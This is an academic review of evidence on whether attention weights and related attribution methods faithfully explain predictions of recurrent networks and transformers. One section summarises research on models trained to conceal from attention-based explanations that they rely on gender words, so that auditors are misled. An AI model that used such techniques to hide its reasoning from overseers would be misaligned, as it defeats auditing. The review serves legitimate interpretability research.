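In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) tested explanation methods on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. In the easiest task, the label changes to 1 as soon as one particular feature spikes. They scored how well each method ranked the important observations above the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RETAIN scored 0.249, while the other methods scored between 0.926 and 0.968. On two harder tasks RETAIN scored 0.510 and 0.521, but most other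 methods were also close to chance.

The result on the easy task is a serious warning, but it does not measure the quality of the explanations alone. RETAIN can be used to explain only its own predictions, whereas the other methods were applied to a separate network that had learned the task almost perfectly. If RETAIN had not learned the rule, even an accurate explanation of its predictions would score badly.

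RETAIN may also be a poor fit for continuous monitoring. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) compared 14 methods on two intensive-care patients, with measurements every five minutes for a week. RETAIN's values varied smoothly over time but covered a narrow range, and large values tended to appear only after the patient's circulation had failed. The range is likely narrow in part because a softmax over 2,016 time steps gives each step an average weight of 0.0005. Yadav and Subbian also point out that RETAIN's design assumes separate visits. Because they inspected the maps of only two patients, their comparison doesn't show how common these possible problems are.

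*Chain-of-Influence* (2025) objects that models such as RETAIN treat medical events largely as independent contributors. This describes the explanation fairly, since it gives each code one number and shows no interactions, but it describes the prediction less accurately, because every code can affect the weights of all the others.

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging evidence for attention. They tested explanations by removing features and recording the change in the prediction, using three tasks based on hospital records and two models with attention, a transformer and a recurrent network with an added attention layer. The most faithful method overall multiplied the attention weights by their gradients. It beat integrated gradients in four of the six combinations of model and task and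 ran about 15 times faster. Adding the attention layer hardly changed the recurrent network's accuracy.

In the three-word example, the gradients of the score with respect to the three weights are 0.1, 2.0 and −0.5, so this product gives contributions of 0.07, 0.40 and −0.05. Fan and colleagues did not test RETAIN or attention weights on their own, so their result supports using attention weights together with a measure of their effect on the score, but not reading the weights directly as importance.

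## Whether attention weights in recurrent networks explain predictions

For several years, researchers presented attention weights as explanations without testing whether the highlighted words were responsible for the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) knew of no formal test of this assumption, so they ran two in *Attention is not Explanation*. If the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give a different prediction. Neither expectation held consistently for recurrent networks. The dispute that followed concerned both the experiments and what an explanation has to do.

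### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace trained networks to classify texts, answer questions and decide whether one sentence follows from another. A bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, produced a hidden state for each word, and additive attention averaged these states. For comparison, they used a simpler encoder that computes each hidden state from the corresponding word alone.

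They ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by the size of the gradient and by leave-one-out, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

tau = share of word pairs ranked in the same order − share ranked in opposite orders

A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The table gives averages over the test texts, with a range where the averages differ between predicted classes.

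| dataset | LSTM: attention and gradient | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | simple encoder: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| type of anaemia, from hospital notes | 0.42 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.44 | 0.81 |
| bAbI 2 (question answering) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

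The simple encoder's higher values are unsurprising. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, and the simple encoder does not mix information between words, so a word's gradient is its attention weight multiplied by the effect of its own hidden state. In the LSTM, a word also affects the hidden states at other positions, each of which has its own weight, so the connection between a word's gradient and its attention weight is looser.

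Kendall's tau may make the disagreement look worse than it is, because it counts every pair of words equally. Suppose five words have attention weights of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and their shares of the total gradient are 0.90, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Both measures put the first word far above the rest, but tau is −0.2 because they rank the other four in opposite orders. Pearson's correlation, which depends mostly on the large values here, is 0.998. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) reports Pearson correlations for a similar LSTM of 0.80 on IMDB, 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups and only 0.16 on bAbI 2.

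Jain and Wallace anticipated this objection. They argued that noise from unimportant words should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because gradients and leave-one-out both measure effects on the output and so could agree even about minor words, while attention identified only the main ones. Jain and Wallace accept that attention might agree with the other measures on the top few words, which are the ones a reader notices in a heatmap. The low correlations are therefore good evidence against reading the weights as a full ranking, but weaker evidence against using them to find the most important word.

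### Different weights, same prediction

In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. The network gave one negative film review, which contains the phrase "what a waste of time", a 1% probability of being positive. The largest weight was on "waste", but shuffling the weights changed the probability by a median of only 0.006.

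They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured this difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and at most 0.69. For many texts, they found adversarial weights whose divergence from the original ones was close to this maximum. In the film review, the adversarial weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste".

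Two simple cases show how this can happen. As in the earlier three-word review, the score is the weighted average of the scores each position would produce if it had all the weight.

| scores of three positions | original weights | other weights | score with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 1.5 |
| 2, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |

In the first row, every hidden state gives 1.5, so any weights give 1.5. In the second row, the weights matter, since putting all the weight on the third position would give 0. But a search can find a very different set of weights that gives the same average. Shuffling the original weights in this row changes the score by 0.5 two times out of three. So a small change after shuffling is better evidence that the weights are unimportant than the existence of adversarial weights is.

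Converting the score to a probability can hide further differences. Logits of 6 and 8 give probabilities of 0.998 and 0.9997, so a large change in the score of a confident prediction would change the probability by less than the 0.01 limit.

Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the output. But the hidden state at "was" may contain information from "waste", since the LSTM reads in both directions. Moving the weight to "was" might then leave the prediction unchanged because "waste" still determines it. The experiment shows that the prediction barely depends on which positions get the weight, but it does not show which words the prediction depends on.

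Predicting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries was an exception. Shuffling the attention weights changed the network's output substantially, and very different adversarial weights were hard to find. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words, present only in positive cases, are strong evidence of diabetes, so the prediction fails without enough weight on them.

### Erasing hidden states

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by testing only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their networks sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible classes.

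Removing the position with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the predicted class, even though these networks typically averaged ten or fewer sentences. One reason may be that texts repeat information. If several sentences of a question mention sport, any one of them may be enough to classify it.

Serrano and Smith removed positions in ranked order until the predicted class changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. They compared the attention ranking with a random one and with a ranking by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight.

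A variation on the earlier review "film superb slow" shows how attention can rank words worse than the gradient does. The weights are still 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but the positions' scores are now 0.1, 2 and −1. The total is 0.37, so the review counts as positive. Removing "film", which has the largest weight, raises the score to 1, and the score becomes negative only when "superb" is removed too. The gradient ranks "superb" first, and removing that word alone lowers the score to about −0.04.

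Attention usually did better than the random ranking but often much worse than the gradient. In each of the 16 networks whose encoder mixes information between positions, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention in at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more. The gradient has some advantage here because it estimates the effect of the weights that the test removes. Still, the result confirms that a large attention weight does not necessarily mean a large contribution.

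The encoder strongly affected how many removals it took to change the class. In networks that averaged over all the words of a text, the class changed after far fewer removals when each hidden state covered only a few neighbouring words than when a recurrent network had read the whole text. It changed after even fewer when the hidden states did not mix words at all, and attention then did about as well as the gradient or better. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that recurrent encoders spread the evidence over many positions. However, accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 62.3% with the recurrent encoder to 58.2% with no encoder.

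### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. The network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and chose new weights separately for each text, so no trained network had produced the "alternative explanations". Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four other tests, using LSTM classifiers.

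The first test replaces the learned weights with equal ones and trains the network again. This lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. They conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and drop the two news datasets. This also matters for the correlations, because 20 Newsgroups had the lowest ones in the earlier table.

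The second test measures how much the weights vary between networks that differ only in their random starting values. On short film reviews (the SST dataset), eight such networks produced similar weights. On the diabetes task, the weights for negative cases already varied a great deal, so it is less impressive that a search could find different ones.

For the third test, they gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help the simpler network.

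| weights used by the simpler network (F1) | diabetes | anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| from the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| from the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights were more useful than those the simpler network learned itself, although the margin was small on three of the datasets. So the LSTM tends to put weight on informative words.

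The last row uses the fourth test, which repeats Jain and Wallace's search without cutting the connection. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second LSTM to give the same predictions as the first but with attention weights as different as possible. On IMDB, the second model's weights had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original's, close to the maximum of 0.69, and its F1 score of 0.905 was as good as the original's. On the diabetes task, a similar divergence lowered the F1 score to 0.690.

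Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasise that these adversaries are less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace found, and that their weights usually guided the simpler network poorly. But the IMDB result also supports Jain and Wallace, because it shows that two networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights. The poor guidance doesn't refute this, since the adversary's LSTM may have moved the useful information to other positions, where its weights are appropriate, while the simpler network cannot move information. The third test shows that ordinary weights carry information about which words predict the label in general, but not that they explain why this LSTM gave a particular answer.

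### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. The average IMDB review has 179 words, and the network combines their hidden states into a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Jain and Wallace concede that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, but they think the model should then highlight all of them.

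Like the earlier disagreement about leave-one-out, this one is over whether to explain an output by what would change it or by what produced it. If every hidden state gives 1.5 and the first position has a weight of 0.8, that position supplies 1.2 of the score, even though moving its weight elsewhere would change nothing. Finding other weights that give the same prediction therefore refutes the claim that the prediction depended on where the weight was, but not the claim that the network built its average mostly from that position. The second claim is only about hidden states, though a user who sees a highlighted word will usually take the claim to be about the word.

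Wiegreffe and Pinter say that the answer depends on the kind of explanation someone wants. They see no reason to require an explanation to be unique if it only needs to be plausible. If it must be faithful, they accept that very different weights giving the same prediction are a problem, and they advise against treating attention as the one true account of how inputs lead to outputs. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes their conclusion in the same way and adds that, in their view, the experiments so far had not ruled out attention as an explanation.

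Later results suggest that the task matters. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for question answering and sentence inference, but the method did not produce different weights for these tasks. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) compares only what it calls the effective part of the weights. When adversarial weights kept the prediction nearly the same, their effective part was close to that of the original weights. If this holds generally, many adversaries change the part of a heatmap that does not affect the output.

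Even when a network needs attention, it may not need the particular weights it learned. Jain and colleagues found that adding attention to an LSTM that reads clinical notes raised its AUC from 0.74 to 0.83 for predicting death within a year. They then replaced the learned weights with ones based on the coefficients of a logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed importance whatever its context. Without retraining, the AUC was still 0.80, although the two sets of weights could differ considerably. The replacement weights also favoured predictive words, so they were not arbitrary, but a doctor looking at a heatmap of them would have seen a different explanation.

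### Networks that hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, agree that swapping attention weights after training proves little, because nobody would see those weights in practice. They instead trained networks to put almost no attention on chosen words while still relying on those words to make predictions.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, in a dataset where gender was a useful clue. An LSTM with ordinary attention put 50.3% of its weight on words that reveal gender. After the manipulation, that share fell to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A network trained without those words reached 93.3%, so the manipulated network was evidently still using them.

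Three graduate students then looked at heatmaps and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said it had for 66% of the predictions with the original weights and for none with the manipulated ones. They also rated how well the heatmaps captured what drove the predictions, giving the originals 3.00 out of 4, the manipulated ones 2.67, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial ones 1.00. The adversarial weights scored low because they usually concentrated on one uninformative word. The manipulated weights still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine", which made them more convincing and therefore more dangerous.

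In a second task, Pruthi and colleagues labelled biographies by the person's gender, which they assigned from the pronouns alone. After training a manipulated LSTM, they set its remaining attention on the pronouns to exactly zero. It still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because the recurrent connections had already carried the information to neighbouring positions. In the same test, the accuracy of a network without recurrent connections fell to about 50%. That network had stayed accurate under manipulation by giving the pronouns much larger vectors, which compensated for the small attention weights, just as 0.01 × 100 equals 0.5 × 2.

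The manipulation worked less well when the task was to judge a film review followed by an irrelevant sentence. Hiding the LSTM's use of the review lowered its accuracy from 76.9% to about 61%. In translation, where attention seemed to align words between languages, the weight on the matching source words fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, but the BLEU score dropped only from 24.4 to 23.7.

These networks show that a low attention weight doesn't prove that a network ignores a word. An auditor who has only a heatmap from the company under investigation cannot rule out this kind of deception. The networks don't show that ordinary training produces such deception.

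### Making the weights more faithful

Mohankumar and colleagues tried to make attention weights explain predictions better by making the hidden states less alike. They measured the similarity of the states in a text by the average cosine between each state and their mean. This is 1 if all the states point in the same direction. For ordinary LSTMs it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random vectors. If the states are similar, different weights give similar averages, as in the example where every state gives 1.5. But the IMDB value of 0.69 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so the states are far from identical and similarity is probably only part of the explanation.

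Adding a penalty for similar states to the training objective lowered the average cosine on IMDB from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the attention weights now changed the output substantially, and erasing the positions with the largest weights changed the predicted class sooner. The Pearson correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp reviews but fell slightly on sentence inference, from 0.58 to 0.51.

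The new weights also looked more sensible. Punctuation makes up 11.0% of the tokens in the Yelp reviews, but the ordinary LSTM gave it 28.6% of the attention. The penalty reduced this to 3.1%. Human judges preferred the new heatmaps for 72.3% of Yelp reviews, which is evidence that the new weights are plausible.

This is an improvement with a modest downside on most tasks, but it replaces the network instead of explaining the original one. Hidden states that differ from each other also don't necessarily represent their own words. The state at "was" could differ from all the others and still contain information from "waste". Martin Tutek and Jan Šnajder addressed this directly in 2020 by training each hidden state to stay more closely connected to its word.

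### Attention or input saliency

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question whether attention is worth improving as an explanation. They argue that most papers in the dispute are about which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the implied user of the explanation is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Gradients, relevance propagation and occlusion address exactly this question. They usually cover the whole computation from the words to the output, whereas attention describes one step in the middle, after the hidden states have mixed information from different words. Researchers who judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients might as well use the gradients, which take only about one line of code and one backward pass.

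That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because agreement with gradients is a flawed test. Saturation can make gradients wrong and redundancy can make leave-one-out wrong, so the two can also agree because both are wrong. In the small network where either "superb" or "brilliant" is enough, both methods give the two words zero, while attention weights of 0.5 each would be a better description. Jain and Wallace warn against treating their measures as ground truth. They also held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, which left out part of the computation, although leave-one-out lets the weights change and gave similar results.

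The case against raw attention weights does not depend on gradients, however. Using erasure, Serrano and Smith found that attention often failed to identify the hidden states that decided the class. In the pronoun task, Pruthi and colleagues knew which words determined the label, but the attention weights hid them. These results give a developer little reason to prefer the weights alone, though neither shows that gradients would always do better. But in Serrano and Smith's experiments, ranking hidden states by the product of the weights and their gradients often required slightly fewer removals to change the decision than ranking them by the gradients alone.

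Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency methods can be unreliable and that a list of scores for single words cannot fully explain a deep network. They limit their argument to one goal and one user. Attention is still worth studying for anyone who wants to know what the attention layer itself does. Switching to saliency is not enough for an auditor, because a deceptive developer can manipulate gradient maps too.

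## Attention in transformers and in generated text

The recurrent networks in the 2019 dispute had one attention layer, so each text had one set of weights. A transformer has several attention heads in every layer. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 tables of attention weights for each text. Recurrent networks were already hard to interpret because they mix information between positions, and every transformer layer adds more mixing. A large weight in the last layer therefore reveals little about the word at that position.

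Residual connections partly counteract this mixing. A transformer adds the output of each attention layer to the layer's input, so each position keeps some of its own information even if no head attends to it.

### Attention rollout

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They compared the attention weights with leave-one-out scores, computed by replacing one word at a time with a token for unknown words. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer but only −0.11 to 0.29 in the other five.

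Their method, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input words. It averages the attention weights over a layer's heads to get a table W, and then accounts for the residual connection:

A = 0.5 × W + 0.5 × I

Here I is the table in which every position attends only to itself. Multiplying the tables A of all the layers gives the rollout. Each entry of the rollout is the sum of the strengths of all paths from an input word to a position in the last layer, where the strength of a path is the product of the weights along it.

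Suppose a text has two words and the network has two identical layers. The first position attends only to itself, and the second divides its attention equally, so W = [[1, 0], [0.5, 0.5]]. With the residual connection, each layer becomes [[1, 0], [0.25, 0.75]], and the product of the two layers is [[1, 0], [0.4375, 0.5625]]. Information from the first word can move to the second position in the upper layer (0.25 × 1 = 0.25) or in the lower layer (0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875), which gives 0.4375 in total.

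| share of the second position | first word | second word |
|---|---|---|
| last layer's attention weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both layers, no residual connections | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| rollout | 0.4375 | 0.5625 |

For the last layer of the verb network, rollout raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.29 to 0.71. The evidence from DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, is much weaker. On film reviews, the correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for the raw attention weights, compared with 0.54 and 0.46 in the verb network.

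Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the most that could flow from each word. In the example, this gives 0.5 for the first word and 0.75 for the second. Attention flow agreed with gradients somewhat better than rollout did, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection always contribute equally, treats all heads alike and ignores the feed-forward blocks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets it as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden states change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout also gives the same result for every class.

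In models that generate text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, as in the two-word example, so early words gain influence with every layer. After 12 such layers instead of two, rollout would assign 97% of the second position to the first word. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias and recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

### Large weights on small vectors

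In transformers too, a position with a large weight may contribute little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure the contribution as

size of contribution = attention weight × length of the transformed value vector

A short vector can therefore cancel out a large weight.

In BERT, the marker that separates two passages often gets very large weights, although earlier work had found that changing these weights did not affect the predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. They interpret this as a way for a head to do nothing when no word is relevant to it, since its weights must still add up to 1.

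Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although a word's frequency was hardly related to its attention weight. In a German–English translation model, the sizes of the contributions gave more accurate word alignments than the weights did. But a contribution's size doesn't show its direction, so a long vector may have no effect on the score, and two long vectors can cancel each other out.

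In models that generate text, the first few tokens often get a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. These tokens are called attention sinks. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) measured how attention falls with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, tokens 100 positions back appeared to get 3.7 times as much attention as tokens five positions back. They attribute this to measurements that landed on the attention sink at the start of the text.

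Rollout does not distinguish a sink from an informative word. If the first word in the two-word example had a value vector of zero in both layers, none of its information would reach the second position, but rollout would still give it a score of 0.4375. Such a word can affect the output by taking weight away from other words, as "film" did in the three-word review.

### Weighting attention by its gradient

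In 2021, Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf proposed weighting attention by its effect on the score. Their first version combined gradients with relevance propagation. A simpler version uses the attention weights themselves and replaces each layer's table in rollout with

A = I + average over heads of max(0, gradient × attention weight)

The gradient here is with respect to the attention weight. If a position's value vector is zero, giving it more weight has no direct effect, so its gradient is zero. The sink in the example therefore gets 0 instead of 0.4375. The result also depends on the class, because the gradient does. However, setting negative products to zero removes evidence against the class, and the gradient can miss effects that are already saturated.

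The clinical tests by Fan and colleagues favoured multiplying attention by gradients, but results for large language models are less encouraging. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, tested integrated gradients with and without multiplying by attention. They removed prompt sentences in order of importance and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell; lower scores are better. For Qwen 3 8B, multiplying by attention improved the score only from 0.395 to 0.383 on multi-step questions and worsened it from 0.210 to 0.235 on a fact-listing task. They summed attention over all heads and layers before multiplying, so this is not a direct test of the method by Chefer and colleagues, which weights each head separately.

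### Redirecting attention

Dangal and Shakya changed a model's attention to test whether it affects behaviour. They hypothesised that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model carry context forward, so more attention to these tokens should reduce the loss of context over distance. They added up to 2 to the attention logits of all such tokens, in every layer and head of four small language models.

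At the strongest setting, the intervention raised the small average attention weight on these tokens by a relative 16% to 24%, for example from 0.0112 to 0.0139. It did not significantly improve GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. OPT-1.3B did slightly better over distances of 10 to 30 tokens and slightly worse over longer ones. LLaMA-3.2-3B did worse, but only two runs support that result.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain, not because of how much attention they get. They also found that inserting commas between clauses harmed predictions less than inserting random words, and they take this as support. But the random words were also inserted in random places, so position may explain part of the difference.

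The intervention is good evidence that simply increasing attention to these tokens does not help. It is weaker evidence on whether the original weights show what a model used, since the model may already have given these tokens enough attention. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, so the intervention may not have increased attention at longer distances.

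Their last experiment is less convincing. They gave each model four facts about invented names and checked whether it ranked the correct name above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. The results for facts 80 tokens back were:

| model | fall in attention from 5 to 80 tokens back | correct name ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
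| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

They argue that the difference between LLaMA-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B is the opposite of what the fall in attention would predict, but the model whose attention fell more also retrieved fewer names, as one would expect. Three models are too few to establish a relation, but these results don't refute one. A better argument for their view is that OPT-1.3B ranked the correct name first more often at 80 tokens than at 10 (84.0% compared with 36.0%), even though its attention had fallen. However, the facts were further apart in the longer texts, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

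### Learning which heads to use

Averaging attention over heads assumes that every head is equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn one coefficient per head. Their method, AT2, scores each part of the prompt by

score = sum over heads of coefficient × attention from the generated text to that part

Suppose a model has two heads, with coefficients of 2 and 0.1:

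| prompt sentence | attention, head 1 | attention, head 2 | average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

Average attention ranks sentence A first, but AT2 ranks B first because head 1 is the better guide to what the model uses.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from 2,000 examples. They hid about half of the tokens in each example at random, 32 times, and adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted how this changed the probability of the generated text. This takes about 64,000 forward passes for each model. Explaining a new output then takes less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass.

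The main alternative, ContextCite, fits a separate linear model to each example, as LIME does. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it needed at least 32 forward passes per example to be about as accurate as AT2. At that rate, AT2 takes less total compute, including training, after about 2,000 explanations. They measured the fall in probability after removing the five highest-scoring parts, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects of random removals. AT2 consistently did better than gradients and average attention on both measures, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

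*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.94 for ContextCite on other models, which gives an idea of the standard AT2 has to match. The paper also cautions that both measures tend to favour methods based on leave-one-out. This applies to AT2 too, because both its training and the tests use removals. The results therefore show that attention weights can predict what would change an output, but not that they explain how the model produced it.

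Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AT2 does not account for interactions between tokens. Attention also reflects all of the model's candidate words. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to evidence for both, so the explanation for "cat" may include evidence for "dog".

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to image regions, using the average attention of each of 1,152 heads to predict the effect of hiding a region. The predictor is trained only on examples that the model answered correctly, so it may be less reliable for explaining mistakes. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) instead studies how few model calls are enough to approximate the leave-one-out values of all parts of a prompt at once.

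### Tracing influence through generated text

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything generated so far. This makes it harder to attribute an answer to the prompt. If the model first writes out an intermediate result, it can use that result later without using the prompt again. Removing a prompt sentence but keeping the generated text may then barely change the answer, even though the model needed that sentence to produce the intermediate result.

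Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, follows influence through the generated text. It first uses an existing attribution method to score how much each earlier token influences each generated token. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so the influences on each generated token add up to 1.

Suppose that, in a prompt, Tom buys three pens at £2 each and pays with £10. The model generates three tokens: the cost (6), the change (4) and the final answer (4).

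| generated token | price sentence | payment sentence | cost | change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cost | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | – |
| change | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | – |
| answer | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Looking only at direct influence, the answer depends on the payment sentence and not at all on the price. CAGE replaces each generated token's influence with the prompt sentences behind it:

- The cost is 0.9 price and 0.1 payment.
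- The change is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 price and 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 payment.
- The answer is 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 price and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.56 payment.

If W is the table of direct influences, with rows of zeros for the prompt, the calculation for all tokens at once is

total influence = W + W² + W³ + … = W × (I − W)⁻¹

W² covers paths with one intermediate token, and W³ covers paths with two, such as the path from the price to the cost, then to the change, and then to the answer. This resembles rollout, but the paths run through generated tokens instead of layers.

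Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five attribution methods and tested it on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On maths problems with irrelevant sentences added, they measured coverage, the share of relevant sentences whose attribution was 0.5 to 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE improved coverage by 40% on average and raised it in 17 of 20 comparisons. The effect depended on the attribution method. For Llama 3 8B, coverage rose from 0.262 to 0.437 when the method removed one sentence at a time, but fell from 0.160 to 0.151 with integrated gradients.

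Coverage is an imperfect measure of faithfulness because it is based on the assumption that the model used every relevant sentence about equally. On the removal test, which does not need this assumption, CAGE improved the results in every comparison, by an average of 16% on the maths problems and 11% on the other two datasets. These gains are smaller than the 40%. Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE only with methods that add up direct influences, so it is unclear whether CAGE is better than AT2.

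The normalisation also has drawbacks. Setting negative scores to zero hides evidence against an answer, although keeping them made the explanations less faithful in Walker and Ewetz's tests. Because the influences on every generated token add up to 1, CAGE always attributes the whole answer to the prompt. If a model answers "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, CAGE attributes the answer entirely to the words of the question and does not show that the model learned the fact during training.

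Other researchers study influence within the generated reasoning. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) introduces AttriCoT and tests it on four models and five datasets. AttriCoT was almost always more faithful to the model's behaviour than methods that use similar amounts of compute, but a competing method, Thought Anchors-KL, did better for Qwen3-8B on a set of logic puzzles.

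## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

We cannot test an explanation directly because nobody has the correct one to compare it with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew which features mattered to the model would not need a method to estimate them. Without the correct explanation, surprising maps are also hard to interpret because, as Sixt and Landgraf note, we cannot tell whether the method failed or the network behaved unexpectedly.

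If an explanation reflects the model, removing the features it ranks highest should change the output, and changing the network should change the explanation. Researchers test for both effects and also build tasks for which the correct explanation is known in advance. Lyu and colleagues, following Jacovi and Goldberg, add that a test should not depend on the examples' true labels, because a faithful method must also explain wrong predictions.

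### Removing the highest-ranked features

A deletion test removes features in order of importance and plots the score after each step. A faster fall counts as a better explanation. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text models, uses two related measures. The words that an explanation selects are its rationale, and

comprehensiveness = probability with the full text − probability without the rationale

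sufficiency = probability with the full text − probability with only the rationale

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both use the probability of the class the model originally predicted. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. If an explanation scores every word, the benchmark takes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averages the results.

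Suppose a review consists of the words "superb", "brilliant", "film" and "overall". As in the small network, the score is 1 if the review contains "superb" or "brilliant" and 0 otherwise. The table shows how far the score falls when we remove, or keep only, the top one, two or three words.

| ranking | fall after removing top 1, 2, 3 | comprehensiveness | fall when keeping only top 1, 2, 3 | sufficiency |
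|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb, brilliant, film, overall | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| superb, film, brilliant, overall | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| film, overall, superb, brilliant | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 |

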